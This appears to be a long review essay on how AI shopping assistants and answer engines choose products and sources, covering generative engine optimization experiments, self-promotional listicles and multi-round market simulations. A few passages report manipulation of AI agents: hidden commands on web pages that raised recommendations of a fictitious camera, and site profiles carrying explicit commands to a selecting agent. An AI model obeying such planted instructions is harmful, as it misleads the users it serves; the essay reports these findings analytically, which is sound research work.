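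The people with chatbots spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average, but the items they bought had no better ratings. They also trusted the chatbots less than the search group trusted ordinary search, so greater trust doesn't explain the extra spending. Zac and Gal attribute it partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to show best sellers, whereas the chatbots directed people towards established brands, which often charge more.

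This seems to conflict with the ACES result that models are about as sensitive to price as people are. The results may differ because ACES puts all eight products and their prices on the page, whereas a chatbot has to suggest products before anyone can compare their prices. A cheap shirt from an unknown maker can't be chosen if the chatbot doesn't suggest it.

It is harder to say whether the buyers were worse off. Ratings are a poor measure of quality, and clothes from a familiar brand might fit better or last longer in ways that ratings don't capture. The experiment also covered only cheap clothing. Salvi and colleagues came closer to measuring welfare in two experiments with 2,012 people, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises. A persuasive chatbot made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. Participants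 could then keep the book or take $1 instead, and those who had used the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep theirs. This test would miss a buyer who got a worse book than she could have had but still valued it at more than $1.

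## What producers gain by rewriting listings for language models

The mousepad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1 when only its title was changed. Consultants now sell such rewrites as generative engine optimization (GEO), often promising 40% more visibility. That number comes from an experiment on one stage of a longer process, and a later test of mostly the same edits found very little gain.

### From a page to an answer

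When a commuter asks an AI assistant for comfortable headphones under $150, the assistant may search the web or answer from what its model learned in training. If it searches, it turns her question into one or more queries, then retrieves and ranks a set of pages. The top few go into the model's *context*, the text it reads before it answers. The model cites some of these pages in its answer, and she may click on one.

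Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks down the chance that an answer cites a particular page:

chance of citation = chance of a search × chance of retrieval, given a search × chance of citation, given retrieval.

Suppose 10,000 people ask ChatGPT about headphones. In one set of tests in the survey, ChatGPT skipped the web search 58% of the time, so at that rate it would search for 4,200 of them. If it retrieves the headphone maker's page in 10% of those searches and cites it in 30% of those cases, the page gets 126 citations. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Ray, 2026) cites a Pew study in which people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it on only 1% of visits. If the same share applied here, the 126 answers would produce one or two clicks across all the sources they cite,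 including the maker's page.

The maker has little influence over whether the assistant searches. It can affect retrieval through the words on its page and the links to it, which is ordinary search engine optimisation. Most GEO research concerns what happens after the model receives the page.

### A 41% larger share of the answer

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues named the practice in *GEO* (2023). For each question, they gave the text of the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. They then chose one of the five pages at random, used a language model to rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. Their main measure was the page's share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to earlier sentences. In a ten-sentence answer, a word in the first sentence counts roughly two and a half times as much as a word in the last.

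Unedited pages had an average share of 19.3%, close to the 20% each would get if five pages had equal shares. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%, or about 16 more words in a 200-word answer.

The experiment did not test whether the 41% gain would bring more readers, because nobody read the answers or clicked on anything. It also did not test retrieval, because the model had the page from the start. If the headphone maker achieved the same gain, it would still have 126 citations, with a few more words attached to each. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, the researchers again supplied the pages. Quotations raised the share there from 24.1% to 29.1%, about half the relative gain in the first experiment.

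The five pages' shares of the answer always add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. When all five added references to sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth more than doubled its share, while the top page lost 30% of its share. Aggarwal and colleagues see this as an opportunity for small publishers, who can't collect as many links as large ones. Readers benefit only if Google had underrated the fifth page. If Google was right to rank it last, more of their answer now comes from a worse source.

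### The same edits in a second test

In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues repeated most of these edits with the same instructions and added two more. They used about 1,900 queries in six domains, three for products (retail goods, video games and books) and three for questions (general web queries, news and debates). In the shopping tasks, a model usually read ten product descriptions and recommended five. They measured how many places the edited product moved up in the answer's citation order.

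In the table, the first column of figures comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, and the other two are for retail goods in C-SEO Bench.

| Edit | Share of the answer, GPT-3.5 | Places gained, GPT-4o mini | Places gained, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 0 | 0 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| References to sources | 24.6% | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| Smoother prose | 24.7% | 0.06 | −0.48 |
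| Statistics | 25.2% | −0.07 | −0.82 |
| Quotations | 27.2% | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| Summary for AI models at the top of the page | – | 0.36 | −0.32 |
| No edit, but first place in the context | – | 2.77 | 1.61 |

Puerto and colleagues found a significant gain in only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain they count (their results table has 60). The summary for AI models helped retail goods and video games, and a rewrite that combined several techniques helped retail goods. All three gains were with GPT-4o mini, and no edit helped significantly in any domain with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the best edit was risky for an individual seller, since it moved 26% of retail products up and 13% down, and left the rest where they were. Being first in the context raised a product by nearly eight times as many places as the best edit did.

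The gains also shrank as more of the ten products adopted the same edit, and approached zero when all ten had it. This is partly because a product can move up only if another moves down.

Martinez reconciles the two studies by pointing out that they measure different things. A page can get 54 words of an answer instead of 39 and still be the third one cited. Puerto and colleagues give much the same explanation, but they also argue that the discounted word counts in the earlier paper show no general benefit. The published figures don't support that second claim. Quotations raised the share from about 19% on both measures to 27.2% with the discount for position and 27.8% without it. For GPT-3.5, the gain in words seems to have been real.

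Across the 45 studies, the most reliable advantages were relevance to the question and a high position in the context. In one experiment with 252,000 trials and six models, explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting alone did little. Newer systems learn what a model tends to select instead of following fixed rules. One of them, AutoGEO, reported an average gain of 36%, but only for five pages that the model already had.

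A rewrite can also make a page harder to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, which simulates search, including retrieval and ranking, over 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to be among the first 20 results, 16% less likely to be among the ten left after a second ranking, and 6% less likely to be cited. The headphone maker's citations would fall from 126 to 121 if a rewrite raised its chance of being cited once retrieved from 30% to 36% but lowered its chance of being retrieved from 10% to 8%.

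There is little evidence about how rewriting affects actual visits. On one website in the survey, visits from ChatGPT to rewritten pages grew 5.7-fold, but visits to untouched pages also grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. The edits multiplied visits by an estimated 1.8 in a statistical model, though a stricter check gave a 16% chance of seeing such a difference if the edits did nothing. Martinez found no technique that reliably produced lasting increases in either retrieval or clicks across several engines.

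### New titles in the mock shop

When a shopping agent sees all the products on one page, there is no retrieval step, so the wording of a listing should matter more. Allouah and colleagues tested this in their mock shop. For each of eight product categories, they chose one product at random and recorded how often each of three agents bought it in 200 trials. Then they gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it for a better title without made-up features. They used its first suggestion and ran the same 200 trials again.

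The new title significantly raised sales in six of the 24 combinations of category and agent. With that many comparisons, one might look significant by chance, but probably not six. The largest gains were 23.6 percentage points for an iPhone case with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.8 for the mousepad with GPT-4.1. The average change across all categories was 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 for Gemini and 5.6 for GPT-4.1. If the eight products had started with equal sales, a gain of 5.6 points would mean 45% more sales for one of them, which is a lot for a new title.

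The old mousepad title was a long string of names for the same object, such as "Desk Mat" and "Desk Blotter". The new one was shorter, called the pad "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front. Both versions gave the material, colour and exact dimensions, so a shopper learned almost nothing new. The extra sales came at the expense of Amazon Basics and other rivals, whose products hadn't changed either. GPT-4.1 both wrote this title and chose the product, but a bias towards its own writing can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain was with Gemini.

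These results look better for sellers than those of C-SEO Bench, possibly because the seller's model knew which competing products were selling and could imitate their titles. Another e-commerce study in Martinez's survey, *E-GEO* (2025), fits this explanation. Ten of the 15 rules of thumb it started with had no effect or made things worse, but instructions that the researchers systematically improved did better. The successful instructions were similar across product types, which suggests that sellers may not need different ones for every product.

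### Companies that rank themselves first

Many software companies publish lists of the best products in their field and rank their own first. Ray, a search consultant, considers this one of the most effective ways so far to influence AI answers. She examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 100 queries such as "best help desk software" on three dates between April and June 2026. Eighty queries produced an AI Overview. The overviews cited 323 of these lists, but in 224 cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that published the list.

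Pylon put itself first in its list of help-desk software. Google cited the list but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which were also on it, so Pylon may have paid to promote its competitors.

Ray believes that Google has changed how it treats such lists, but her 69% figure doesn't establish this because she had no comparison group. Suppose Google would normally recommend an obscure help-desk company in 5% of its answers. If publishing a list raised that to 31%, the list would have worked well, but Ray would still have found that 69% of the lists failed. The companies that Google did recommend generally had many more links and mentions on other sites, so it might have recommended them even without the lists.

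A change over time would be better evidence. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ray's figure for cited lists that came without a recommendation had reached 83% by October. If she counted the same way both times, the share that came with a recommendation fell from 31% to 17%. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* found in March that the lists "worked", but it counted citations, which Pylon also got.

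Ray has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks. Her clients include companies that lost Google traffic after publishing hundreds of such lists, and Rijo notes that consultancies in Ray's field sell audits and recovery work. Peec AI sells tools for tracking visibility in AI answers, so it has a reason to treat citations as a success.

If Google does now favour companies with more links and mentions elsewhere, companies will gain less by praising themselves, but unknown companies with good products will also find it harder to reach buyers. The chatbots in Zac and Gal's clothing experiment already steered people towards established brands.

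### An invented concept in AI search

Experiments in which researchers supply the pages do not show whether a producer can get a new page into an AI answer. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten public AI search tools in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In April 2026 they posted articles on three subjects: a made-up concept that did not yet appear on the web, an opinion on a topic that people already discussed, and a made-up product. The articles contained distinctive phrases that the researchers could recognise in the tools' answers. For the next seven days, they asked the tools about each subject.

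The last two columns of the table cover only the tools that cited an article, starting from the day they first did so.

| Subject | Tools that cited an article within a week | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated its phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The made-up concept was the easiest case because no other pages discussed it, whereas a question about headphones has thousands of competing pages. The opinion articles probably did so much worse because their topics had already been discussed elsewhere. The product results are a better guide to shopping. Only three Chinese tools (Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen) cited the made-up product, while ChatGPT, Google, Grok and Perplexity never did. A citation was also weak evidence that an article had influenced the answer, since only four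 of 85 answers repeated anything distinctive from the product articles even after a tool had started citing them.

Still, when the researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites connected with domains that AI search tools often cite, 15 of the sites had low or moderate barriers. The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote another made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and within an hour one tool had cited one of them and repeated its marked phrases. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't establish a success rate. But almost anyone can afford $14, and heavy promotion can signal quality only if makers of bad products can't afford it.

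### Edits that inform, please or deceive

If the headphone maker adds the headphones' weight and says that the pads fit over glasses, the commuter can choose better, and so can a model acting for her. The edit improves the listing even if the maker only wanted to get the model to choose its headphones.

The mousepad's new title suited the machine but told the buyer little. Producers do something similar when they have a language model rewrite accurate text because other models favor machine-written prose. Both are gaming, although buyers lose little when the competing products are equally good.

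Other edits deceive, either with false claims or with hidden instructions to the model. In one study that Martinez cites, manipulative text on a web page raised the rate at which a commercial AI system recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%. *CORE* (2026), also in the survey, often moved a product from last place to first in a list of ten, but its method could invent reviews. In both experiments, researchers supplied or controlled the pages, so the results show only what deception can do once a model is reading the text.

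Martinez proposes four tests for an honest edit. The facts and qualifications must remain true, and any statistics, reviews or references must be real. The page must inform readers and not give hidden commands to the model. The producer must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. These tests catch deception, but the mousepad title passes all four. To find out whether an edit informs people or only makes the model more likely to select the product, someone would have to show buyers both versions and see whether they choose better with the new one.

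Without checking the facts, it is hard to say whether the edits that gained the most words in the first GEO paper inform readers or deceive them. In one example, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The example gives no source for the figure, and the answer engine could not determine from the sentence alone whether it was true or the model had made it up. Other experiments in Martinez's survey found that when pages conflict, models tend to favour text that closely matches the question, often over text with signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references.

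Self-ranking lists can pass the first three tests but fail the last. Even if everything Pylon wrote about Zendesk is accurate, its list misleads anyone who mistakes it for an independent comparison.

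## What repeated adaptation does to a whole market

Most experiments on rewriting change a listing once and measure the result. In a real market, a headphone maker keeps a new title that works, and rivals who lose sales try something else, so a month later the curator is choosing from different listings. Four simulations from 2026 run this process over many rounds.

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, repeatedly rewrote documents towards what a language-model ranker favoured. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, let websites revise the short profiles an agent uses to pick its sources. In Affonso's *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform and its sellers learn to exploit a shopping agent's biases. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, gave half the customers in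 a car rental market an AI assistant and tracked how the sellers responded.

| | What adapts | What stays fixed | Stand-in for welfare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The text of documents | The ranker | Another model's quality scores | Looking like a winner becomes weaker evidence of quality |
| Guo and colleagues | The profiles of 10 websites out of 100 | The documents | Relevance of the chosen sites, as graded by a model | Down 1.25 points out of 100 |
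| Affonso | The platform's display, the sellers' gaming and payments | Products, prices and the agent | Quality minus price | Down 37.1%, but up 9.6% if only the sellers learn |
| Huang and Xiao | Six sellers' rates, fees and small print | The models that play renters and assistants | Spending per day | Assistants save $8.70 instead of $13.70, with no detectable cost to other renters |

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

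Gao and colleagues started with documents from C-SEO Bench, the test in which most GEO edits gained very little. They used 20 queries in each of six domains, with five to ten documents per query. Each round goes as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the program averages the ranks.
2. The program measures 25 features of every document, such as its length and number of headings, and finds the five that best separate the top 10% from the rest. The winners' average on these five features becomes the target.
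3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites some of the other documents to bring them closer to the target, with instructions to keep the facts. Each document has about a 29% chance of a rewrite in any round.

Every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The rewriter acts much like a headphone maker that notices the top pages have short paragraphs and a lot of bold type, and tells an assistant to copy that formatting.

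The main measure is

ρ = the Spearman correlation between a document's closeness to the target and its quality score.

Spearman's correlation (ρ) compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When ρ is high, the documents that look most like winners also tend to be the best ones.

| | ρ at the start | ρ after 5 rounds | ρ after 20 rounds | Quality at the start | Quality after 20 rounds |
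|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

ρ fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. If the changes were only noise, all six would be falls about once in 64 tries. But ρ was low from the start, so looking like a winner was never much of a guide to quality. About four fifths of the average fall came in the first five rounds, and there was no further fall after the tenth, so the simulation doesn't show a market that keeps getting worse.

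Quality and ρ often did not move together. Retail documents got better while ρ fell, so a laboratory that tested only the average retail product would have reported an improvement. Books lost the most quality, although their ρ could hardly fall any further.

To check whether any repeated rewriting would lower ρ, Gao and colleagues also rewrote documents towards randomly chosen targets. ρ changed by +0.001 for retail (−0.047 in the main runs), +0.014 for debate (−0.065) and −0.036 for news (−0.104). This suggests copying winners caused most of the fall in the main runs. The debate comparison is weak, however, because ρ started at 0.009 in the random version and could hardly have fallen.

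The main weakness is that ρ measures resemblance to the winners on five features, not the correlation between rank and quality, and those features change from round to round. If the ranker kept putting good documents first for reasons that none of the five features captures, ρ would still fall. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what producers learn from copying winners than about whether a reader can trust the top result.

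Repeated rewriting also lets errors accumulate. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4% of them, and this rate did not rise over time. But a typical document is rewritten five or six times in 20 rounds, so at that rate roughly one document in six would pick up an invention. Some instructions may have encouraged this by asking for more quotations from experts, although the general rules prohibited making any up.

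There was little homogenisation in CHASE, although the name stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation". After 20 rounds, documents that answered the same query were about as similar to each other as before, and retail documents had become slightly less alike.

### Websites that describe themselves

The ranker in CHASE reads each document in full. In WILDREGISTRY, the simulation by Guo and colleagues, an agent chooses websites before it sees any of their documents. It reads a profile of up to 75 words from each of 100 sites and sends the user's request to a few of those sites. They search their own collections and return documents, and another agent writes an answer that cites some of the documents.

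The requests come from a real log of 4,675 searches over 60 active days. Ten of the 100 sites can revise their profiles after each day, and the other 90 never change. The ten sites can use only their own records of which requests they received and which of their documents an answer cited. They can add up to eight terms to a sentence that begins "Also consider this site for query families involving".

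GPT-4o graded documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to each request. From these grades, Guo and colleagues computed how close the agent's top five sites came to the best possible five, on a scale from 0 to 100. This score for selection quality was 51.91 with the original profiles and 50.66 when the ten sites could adapt. Over the same period, those sites' exposure, meaning their share of the space in final answers, rose 48.6%, from about 5.1% to 7.6%.

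Academia.edu, for example, added "research" and "sustainability" to its profile, and the agent then chose it for a request about the history of golf tourism in Spain. The agent had also chosen it for several similar requests, but no answer had ever cited what it returned.

The harm came from requests for which none of the ten sites had anything relevant. Selection quality on those requests fell by 2.66 points, because the ten sites took places from sites that could have helped. When at least one of the ten had something relevant, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

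The market then settled. The adaptive sites changed their terms at 39% of their opportunities in the first 20 days, but at only 2.5% (five of 200) in the last 20. Each site's goal measures only its own exposure, so a site whose profile wins irrelevant requests has no reason to change it. Guo and colleagues call the result a harmful approximate equilibrium.

The point where these ten sites settled is an equilibrium only for sites that limit themselves to this kind of rewriting. In a shorter test, profiles with explicit commands to the selecting agent brought 2.38 times as much exposure as ordinary rewriting and lowered selection quality by another 6 points.

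The loss of 1.25 points is about 2.4% of the original score, and the quality of the documents cited in the answers fell by only 0.47 points. The published 95% interval for the loss in selection quality runs from 0.68 to 1.83, but it doesn't account for variation between runs of the simulation. Two complete repeats gave losses of 0.40 and 1.15, and a version with looser limits on profiles gave 2.23. With a Qwen model in place of DeepSeek, selection quality didn't fall. Guo and colleagues built the simulation partly to test their own remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit, so they had some reason to look for a setting in which quality fell.

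More adaptation did more harm. Over 30 days, selection quality fell by 1.60 points with ten adaptive sites and by 2.46 with thirty.

Feedback seems to make adaptation effective. Guo and colleagues also tried four methods from earlier research, including keyword stuffing. A site applied each method once and never revised it. None raised exposure noticeably, and none harmed users.

### Ranking by payment

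In the simulations by Gao and by Guo, the curator has no interest of its own. Affonso adds a platform that earns money when the winning seller has paid for prominence. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on payments and which product gets a badge. Six sellers decide how much to pay and how aggressively to game their descriptions. All of them use Q-learning, meaning they keep a running estimate of what each action earns, usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try another. Each simulation lasts 20,000 rounds.

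The shopping agent isn't a language model but a formula:

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses.

First place on the page adds 1.30 to U, second or third place adds 0.90, and a badge adds 1.20. Gaming adds up to 1.50 and has the greatest effect in first place. As in the model fitted to the mock shop, a product's chance of selection is proportional to e^U. Human welfare is consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

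| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only (ranking by quality) | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Joint learning lowers surplus by more than twice the 17.4% that the separate effects add up to. Affonso calls this *vertical tacit collusion*. A platform and its sellers are at different levels of the market and never make an agreement, but each profits from exploiting the same agent, and each makes the other's exploitation more effective. Competition law would have trouble with this because it normally covers some form of coordination between competitors.

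Gaming by sellers alone helps buyers, perhaps because it works best for the product ranked first, which under quality ranking is already the best one. If all six sellers game as hard as they can, the best product's share of sales rises from 61% to 71%, and surplus rises to about 0.34. Affonso argues instead that better sellers have higher margins and can afford more gaming, so gaming signals quality, as in the old argument about advertising. That explanation doesn't fit this model, where gaming costs sellers nothing.

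What happens when the platform ranks by payment depends on the score

(1 − w) × quality + w × payment,

where payment runs from 0 to 1. As long as w is below 1, sellers who pay the same amount stay in order of quality. At w = 1, quality no longer counts. Affonso fixed w at various levels and let only the sellers learn. At 0, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, their adaptation raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9%. At 1, it lowered surplus by 69%. Affonso concludes that the platform is a gatekeeper whose ranking decides whether gaming helps or harms buyers.

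That conclusion is plausible, but the numerical evidence for it is weak. The smallest nonzero payment takes 0.30 from each sale, more than the entire margin of each of the three worst sellers, so they can't profit by buying the top place. When both sides learn, the platform's revenue implies an average winning payment of only 0.18 on the sellers' original scale from 0 to 2, so most winners must have paid nothing. If everyone pays nothing and quality doesn't count, all the sellers are tied, and the result may depend heavily on how the program breaks ties.

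The platform-only figure, a loss of 27.0%, has a similar problem. Sellers pay nothing in that version, so the platform earns nothing whatever it does and has no feedback to learn from. The loss must therefore come from more or less arbitrary displays, not from a profitable strategy the platform has learned. The claim that joint harm exceeds the sum of its parts depends on this figure.

Affonso also tested an agent with no biases, and nearly all the harm from joint learning disappeared. But this compares the unbiased agent with its own baseline, which is low. The formula gives so little weight to quality and price that, without the bonuses, the agent chooses almost at random. Its average surplus with the published parameters is about 0.14. Buyers in this model do better with the biased agent, even when the platform and sellers exploit it. That agent gets nearly all its information about quality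 from the platform's ordering.

Real models respond to quality more than Affonso's formula assumes. With Claude Sonnet 4 choosing in the mock shop, an extra 0.1 stars raised a listing's odds of selection by more than half. In the formula, going from the worst product's quality to the best product's raises the odds by only 11%, before accounting for the higher price. An agent that can judge products for itself depends less on the platform, so the harm in a real shop could be much smaller.

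### Rental cars and hidden fees

Huang and Xiao's six sellers rent out cars and, unlike Affonso's, can change their prices. The daily rate is misleading because it is a poor proxy for what a renter will pay. The sellers charge about $70 a day, although each rental costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees in the small print. One is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which a renter can avoid only by driving to a petrol station. The other is an optional extra of up to $12, which the seller preselects and the renter can cancel online before a deadline.

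Language models play the sellers, 200 renters and the assistants. The sellers have a pricing tool and can change their rates and fees, hide the fees deeper in the contract or make cancellation harder. Half the renters get an assistant that reads the small print and, once the renter approves, cancels the extra. Huang and Xiao ran several versions of each market with the same renters and random draws. The sellers could respond to the assistants in some versions, and their terms stayed frozen in others.

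An assistant saved its user $13.70 a day when sellers' behavior was held fixed, and $8.70 once sellers had adapted. Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 and recovered about 55% of the fee income they had lost to the assistants. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from a cheaper bill. The other $3.70 came from having a car, because renters without assistants failed to book one on about 15% of days and took taxis for $120 instead.

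Economic theory predicts that people without assistants will pay more when others use assistants to avoid fees. Fees from careless customers keep the advertised rate low for everyone. If half the customers stop paying a fee, sellers have to raise the rate, and those without assistants then pay both the higher rate and the fee. In a simpler version of the market, with fixed rules in place of language models, the extra cost was $3.60 a day.

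In the full simulation it was $0.38, with a margin of error of $0.94. Sellers raised the advertised rate, but they also cut or dropped the fees, and the share of rentals on which renters without assistants paid for the optional extra fell by 30 percentage points. Adaptation made the advertised rate a better guide to the total price.

This null result is less reliable than it looks. The first ten markets showed a cost of $1.71 with a margin of error of $1.61, which on its own would count as a real burden. The next twenty showed a saving of $0.28, a bigger difference between the batches than chance would usually produce. The paper also includes the second batch in its main results but describes it as still running in its discussion of limitations.

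Huang and Xiao then varied the market to see what determines who bears the cost. In the fixed-rule version, renters without assistants paid $12.70 a day in fees before the assistants arrived and ended up worse off. In three versions where fees started at $2 to $6, they saved $2.60 to $4.70, although only the largest saving was clearly different from zero. Fee size isn't the whole explanation, because the main simulation also started with $12.70 in fees and shifted hardly any cost onto renters without assistants.

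The results also depended on how the sellers behaved. When the researchers changed only the language model that played the sellers, 87% of sellers' offers carried no fees, and rates hardly changed. In another test, they announced that the pricing tool would set the fees. Nearly all fees disappeared, and the assistants' saving over the whole run fell from $10.40 to $5.10 because there was less to save. Whether an assistant harms other customers may therefore depend more on who sets the fees than on what the assistant does.

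### What decides whether people gain or lose

Guo and colleagues give a useful formula for a single request. Suppose a rewritten profile moves a share α of the answer from one site to another. The user's gain is

α × (r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ is the relevance of what the new site supplies and r⁻ is the relevance of what the old site would have supplied. If a site takes a fifth of an answer and supplies documents of grade 0 in place of grade 2, the user loses 0.4 of a grade. If the grades are the other way round, she gains as much. The site gains the same exposure in both cases.

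The formula also fits Affonso's market if quality minus price replaces relevance. Gaming moves sales towards the top-ranked product. Buyers gain when products are ranked by quality, because the top product is then the best one, but it could be any product if ranking depends only on payment.

Whether the effect is positive or negative therefore depends on whether the curator has information about quality that producers can't write themselves. Affonso's platform can rank by true quality, which no real platform can do. Star ratings are a noisier measure, and sellers can partly buy them, so the 9.6% gain is probably a best case. The agent in WILDREGISTRY sees only the sites' descriptions of themselves, and there the ten adaptive sites mostly displaced sites that would have served users better.

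The formula leaves out changes to the items. In CHASE, rewriting altered the documents, and retail documents improved. In the rental market, the cars stayed the same but the terms changed, and honest prices became more common because hidden fees were no longer profitable. Both changes can benefit people even if the curator chooses no better than before.

Competition among producers doesn't by itself determine whether adaptation harms users. The adaptive websites competed with each other and with 90 other sites, and users ended up slightly worse off. The rental sellers also competed, and renters kept most of the saving. A renter can see on her bill exactly what the fees cost, and an assistant can compare bills in advance, but someone reading an answer can't see the better source that the agent passed over.

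### Simulated buyers and model judges

None of these four simulations used human buyers or searchers. Each used a different substitute, and how much this matters depends on which way that substitute is likely to err.

Huang and Xiao tested their simulated renters before running the market. The renters read the contract terms on 82.5% of days, compared with 0.1% to 1% in field tracking of real shoppers, so they failed a screening test that the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers continued under a fallback rule and limited their claims to a population that reads the terms but often fails to act on them. The simulated renters cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals.

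The error probably makes the outcome for people without assistants look too good. In one variant, Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read. Sellers then obstructed cancellation in about half of their shops, and renters without assistants paid $5.60 more a day, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Real customers resemble these programs at least as much as they resemble tireless readers, so the paper's finding of no detectable cost is the one I would least expect to hold for people.

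Simulated customers are also too willing to buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares them with real purchase outcomes and finds that the distortion is concentrated among people who bought nothing. It notes that in τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, the simulated user can't decline the goal. It also cites a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people playing the same roles, in which the simulators were too cooperative and made the agents look more successful than they were.

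This matters because leaving is one of the main defences people have. In the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues, the threat of people leaving forced creators to add quality. Affonso's agent has to buy one of six products, two of which are worth less than their price. A shopper who could close the page would avoid some of that loss, and sellers of bad products would earn less from gaming.

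Another problem is that model judges may favor the same things as the curator. Language models share a bias toward model-written text, and in CHASE one model scores what another has rewritten. The judge comes from a different company than the ranker and the rewriter, but that helps little if all three share the bias. If Claude Haiku 4.5 scores polished rewrites higher than people would, the documents got worse by more than the scores show, or, for the retail documents, improved by less.

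Gao and colleagues checked the judge against people. Three annotators rated 60 documents and agreed with each other fairly well (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's. That is good enough for a rough measure of quality, but the sample is too small to confirm a fall of 0.068 in ρ, because a correlation calculated from 60 documents has a standard error of about 0.13.

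In WILDREGISTRY, GPT-4o graded the unchanging documents rather than the rewritten profiles, so no site could raise its grades by writing in a style that language models like. The grades are only moderately reliable. One person graded 96 of the same pairs of requests and documents and gave exactly the same grade as GPT-4o in 58% of cases, though nearly all the disagreements were by a single grade. Errors of that size add noise to the comparison, but it is hard to see why they would favour the original profiles over the rewritten ones.

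## What happens when people stop making or checking the choice

Unlike most simulated customers, real shoppers can respond to a bad pair of headphones. The commuter can scroll past a listing that looks wrong, return a pair that hurts, post a one-star review, warn a colleague or shop elsewhere. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman divided such responses into *exit*, where a dissatisfied customer leaves, and *voice*, where she complains. Both can cost the seller money and give the curator information about quality that the seller didn't write.

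### Which corrections survive

She has fewer of these options as machines go from ordering a list to naming three products to buying one.

| | She picks from a ranked list | She picks from an assistant's shortlist | An agent buys for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a bad listing | Yes | Only among the few she sees | Only if she approves each purchase |
| Returning the product | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she knows what the listing promised |
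| Reviewing it or warning others | Yes | Yes | Yes, but she may blame the agent, not the seller |
| Changing shops or assistants | Yes | Yes, but she hasn't seen what the assistant left out | Yes, but she may have seen no alternatives at all |

Skipping takes a second, so it probably gives curators much more data than returns do. An agent that passes over a listing also leaves a record, but only of its own preferences.

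People can still return products, but they may have less reason to. The commuter knew that her battery fell short because she had read that it would last 40 hours. If an agent had bought the headphones, she might have assumed that 25 hours was normal. It is also unclear who pays for an agent's mistakes. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky, and KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's biggest banks are telling consumers to be careful.

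People still check what assistants suggest. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that shoppers reject about six in ten of the suggested products. Shoppers can reject that many without distrusting the assistant, since someone who gets three good suggestions and buys one has rejected 67% of them. In a survey covered by *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026), some shoppers regretted following AI advice, but surveys of regret miss anyone who got a poor product and never found out.

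### Goods that buyers can't judge even after use

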